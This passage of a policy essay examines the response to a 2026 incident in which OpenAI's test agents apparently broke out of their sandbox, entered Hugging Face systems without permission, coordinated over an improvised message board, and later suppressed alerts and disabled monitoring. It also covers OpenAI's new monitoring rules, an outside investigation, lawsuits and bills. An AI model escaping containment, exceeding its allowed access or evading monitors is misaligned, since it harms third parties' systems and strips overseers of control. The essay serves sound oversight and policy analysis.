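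But in late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal system on 4 July, the people who dealt with it didn't know what the other team had seen. They fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed. As with United's near miss in 1974, the most useful warning had not spread beyond the people who first received it.

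OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring. The failure fits a wider pattern. In their summary of an international meeting of AI safety researchers held in Singapore in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them.

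### Who responded, and how fast

OpenAI responded first, immediately pausing some research. Four weeks after its disclosure, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described its new rules. By then the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The rules require monitoring for tests and training in which the more capable models use tools. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

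These changes are substantial, but the incident was only one reason for them. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Outsiders can't tell how much the incident, a warning shot, contributed to the changes and how much the framework, an if-then commitment, did.

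The disclosure also prompted others to look for similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then said it had found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate this incident on its premises for six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. It covers events from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the signs in May and the last days of the incident, when agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing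 important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Senator Josh Hawley complained that they had had "limited visibility" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The law gives air crash investigators access to the wreckage whether or not the airline invites them.

Politicians and lawyers took longer to get started. The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

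| Who acted | What they did | Days | What it required of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | Bill to let the government shut down risky models | 2 | Nothing unless it passes |
| 15 state attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI | 14 | Keep its records |
| OpenAI | New monitoring and security rules | 28 | Rules it sets and can change |
| METR and Redwood Research | Published investigation | 36 | Nothing |
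| Senate subcommittee | Inquiry | 51 | Answer 16 questions |
| A legal advocacy group | Lawsuit | 70 | Nothing unless a court agrees |
| California | Subpoena | 71 | Give investigators information |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demand for documents (when reported) | 86 | Hand over documents |
| California | Lawsuit | 118 | Nothing unless a court agrees |

Almost everything outsiders could compel in those four months concerned information. Hawley opened his inquiry on 10 September and asked for answers by 1 October. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The next day Hawley held a hearing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

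Investigators knew within days whose agents had done it, but testimony at the hearing showed why legal responsibility can be harder to establish. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out that criminal hacking statutes usually require proof of what a person intended, and no person had intended this. Existing laws might still apply, but he expected a lot of confusing case law and preferred a clear new statute.

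In mid-October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October. By then, an incident at one company had led to an inquiry into its main rival as well.

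California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued the company on 16 November, according to Xinhua. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and is a public nuisance. He also alleges that it admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, of which it had disclosed 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

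The fines could be trivial. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, which would come to $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The fines would be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the court to order the company to change how it works and to surrender profits, and those orders would probably matter more.

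### What had changed by December

By early December 2026, OpenAI had changed its practices and its rivals had a strong reason to check theirs, but federal law had not changed. California already had a law on advanced AI, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many such incidents never become public, which would keep everyone outside the companies from getting past the first of the five delays.

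Congress had come closer to acting on AI than it usually does on technology. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state laws. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that there was essentially no time left to pass anything before the November elections. By 4 December there were three serious bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

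The fifth delay is in establishing whether OpenAI's new precautions work, which is still unclear. In early October, Boone reports, the company disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the July incident doubted that better security alone would prevent another. Meanwhile, OpenAI had moved Astra from development in August to public release by November.

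### The government's improvised control over releases

The US government can act much faster than this, and did so a month before the break-in. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

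Decision and enforcement took days because a few officials could use a power they already had against a few companies, which shows that governments aren't always too slow for AI. But outsiders can't easily check how the officials used that power. In November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Without published standards, a company can't tell what would get its model blocked, and voters can't tell whether the withdrawal in June prevented any harm or only delayed Anthropic's customers by three weeks.

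The framework's check before release would also have missed July's break-in, which came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. By December, however, a White House body called the SI Force had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, Hashim and colleagues report. If those auditors examine internal tests, they would cover some of what the June system left out.

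### Good rules, hasty rules or none

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". Many people who worry about AI have counted on such events to make strict rules politically possible. Political scientists call them focusing events and have studied their effects in other fields.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argued that a crisis briefly opens a "window" for new policy. Officials seldom invent a solution in that time and usually take up one that somebody has been promoting for years. The American drug law of 1938 fits this pattern well. It passed within a year of the poisonings described earlier, but a bill had been before Congress since 1933.

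Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997). Earthquakes tended to advance policy because an organised group of scientists and engineers had proposals ready for preventing damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. On oil spills, Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on a law to make polluters pay, largely because members could not settle whether it should override state laws. Seventeen months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states set stricter rules and required new tankers to have double hulls.

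The swine flu campaign of 1976 shows how a warning can produce a hasty response. One soldier died of a new strain in February, and within weeks President Ford had committed the country to vaccinating everyone. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign in December because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysis. The pandemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government, thought it was reasonable to prepare the vaccine but a mistake to decide at the same time to use it, without saying what evidence would change the plan. An if-then commitment would have separated the two decisions.

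A warning can also lead to no change, especially if the damage is slight. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, some of them NASA staff, to judge a manager who had taken a risk with a spacecraft. When the mission escaped disaster only by luck, people rated the manager nearly as highly as when nothing had gone wrong, and much more highly than when the mission failed. They took the near miss as a sign that the system worked. People could easily have drawn the same conclusion from five exposed datasets.

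So far, Congress, the states and the company have all treated the break-in as a serious warning, although other events helped. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people involved who say the senators' bipartisan bill owed more to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September than to the break-in. Coxon, a researcher, had warned that AI could kill everyone. Because the break-in harmed few people, lawmakers may have needed somebody inside the industry to explain what it could lead to.

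These histories support planning ahead in one respect, because the better laws came from drafts written before the disaster. But scholars mostly study events that became famous, so they probably overstate how often a warning leads to action. Reformers also needed the disaster to get their bills passed, having worked on the drug bill for five years and the oil bill for 14 without success. A proposal that can pass only after people have died is of little use against an unrecoverable failure.

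Mengesha doubts that AI policy can follow the same path. Nuclear safety and public health built their response systems over decades, through practice and after accidents. He argues that AI leaves less time to respond and could do more harm, so its institutions have to learn to coordinate before the events that would normally prompt their creation. The three bills now before Congress are at least ready for the next opportunity to legislate, and the oil law gives them a precedent for letting states set stricter rules. If Congress took as long after OpenAI's disclosure as it did after the *Exxon Valdez*, it would pass a law in December 2027. Lifland and his colleagues expect that by then AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers.
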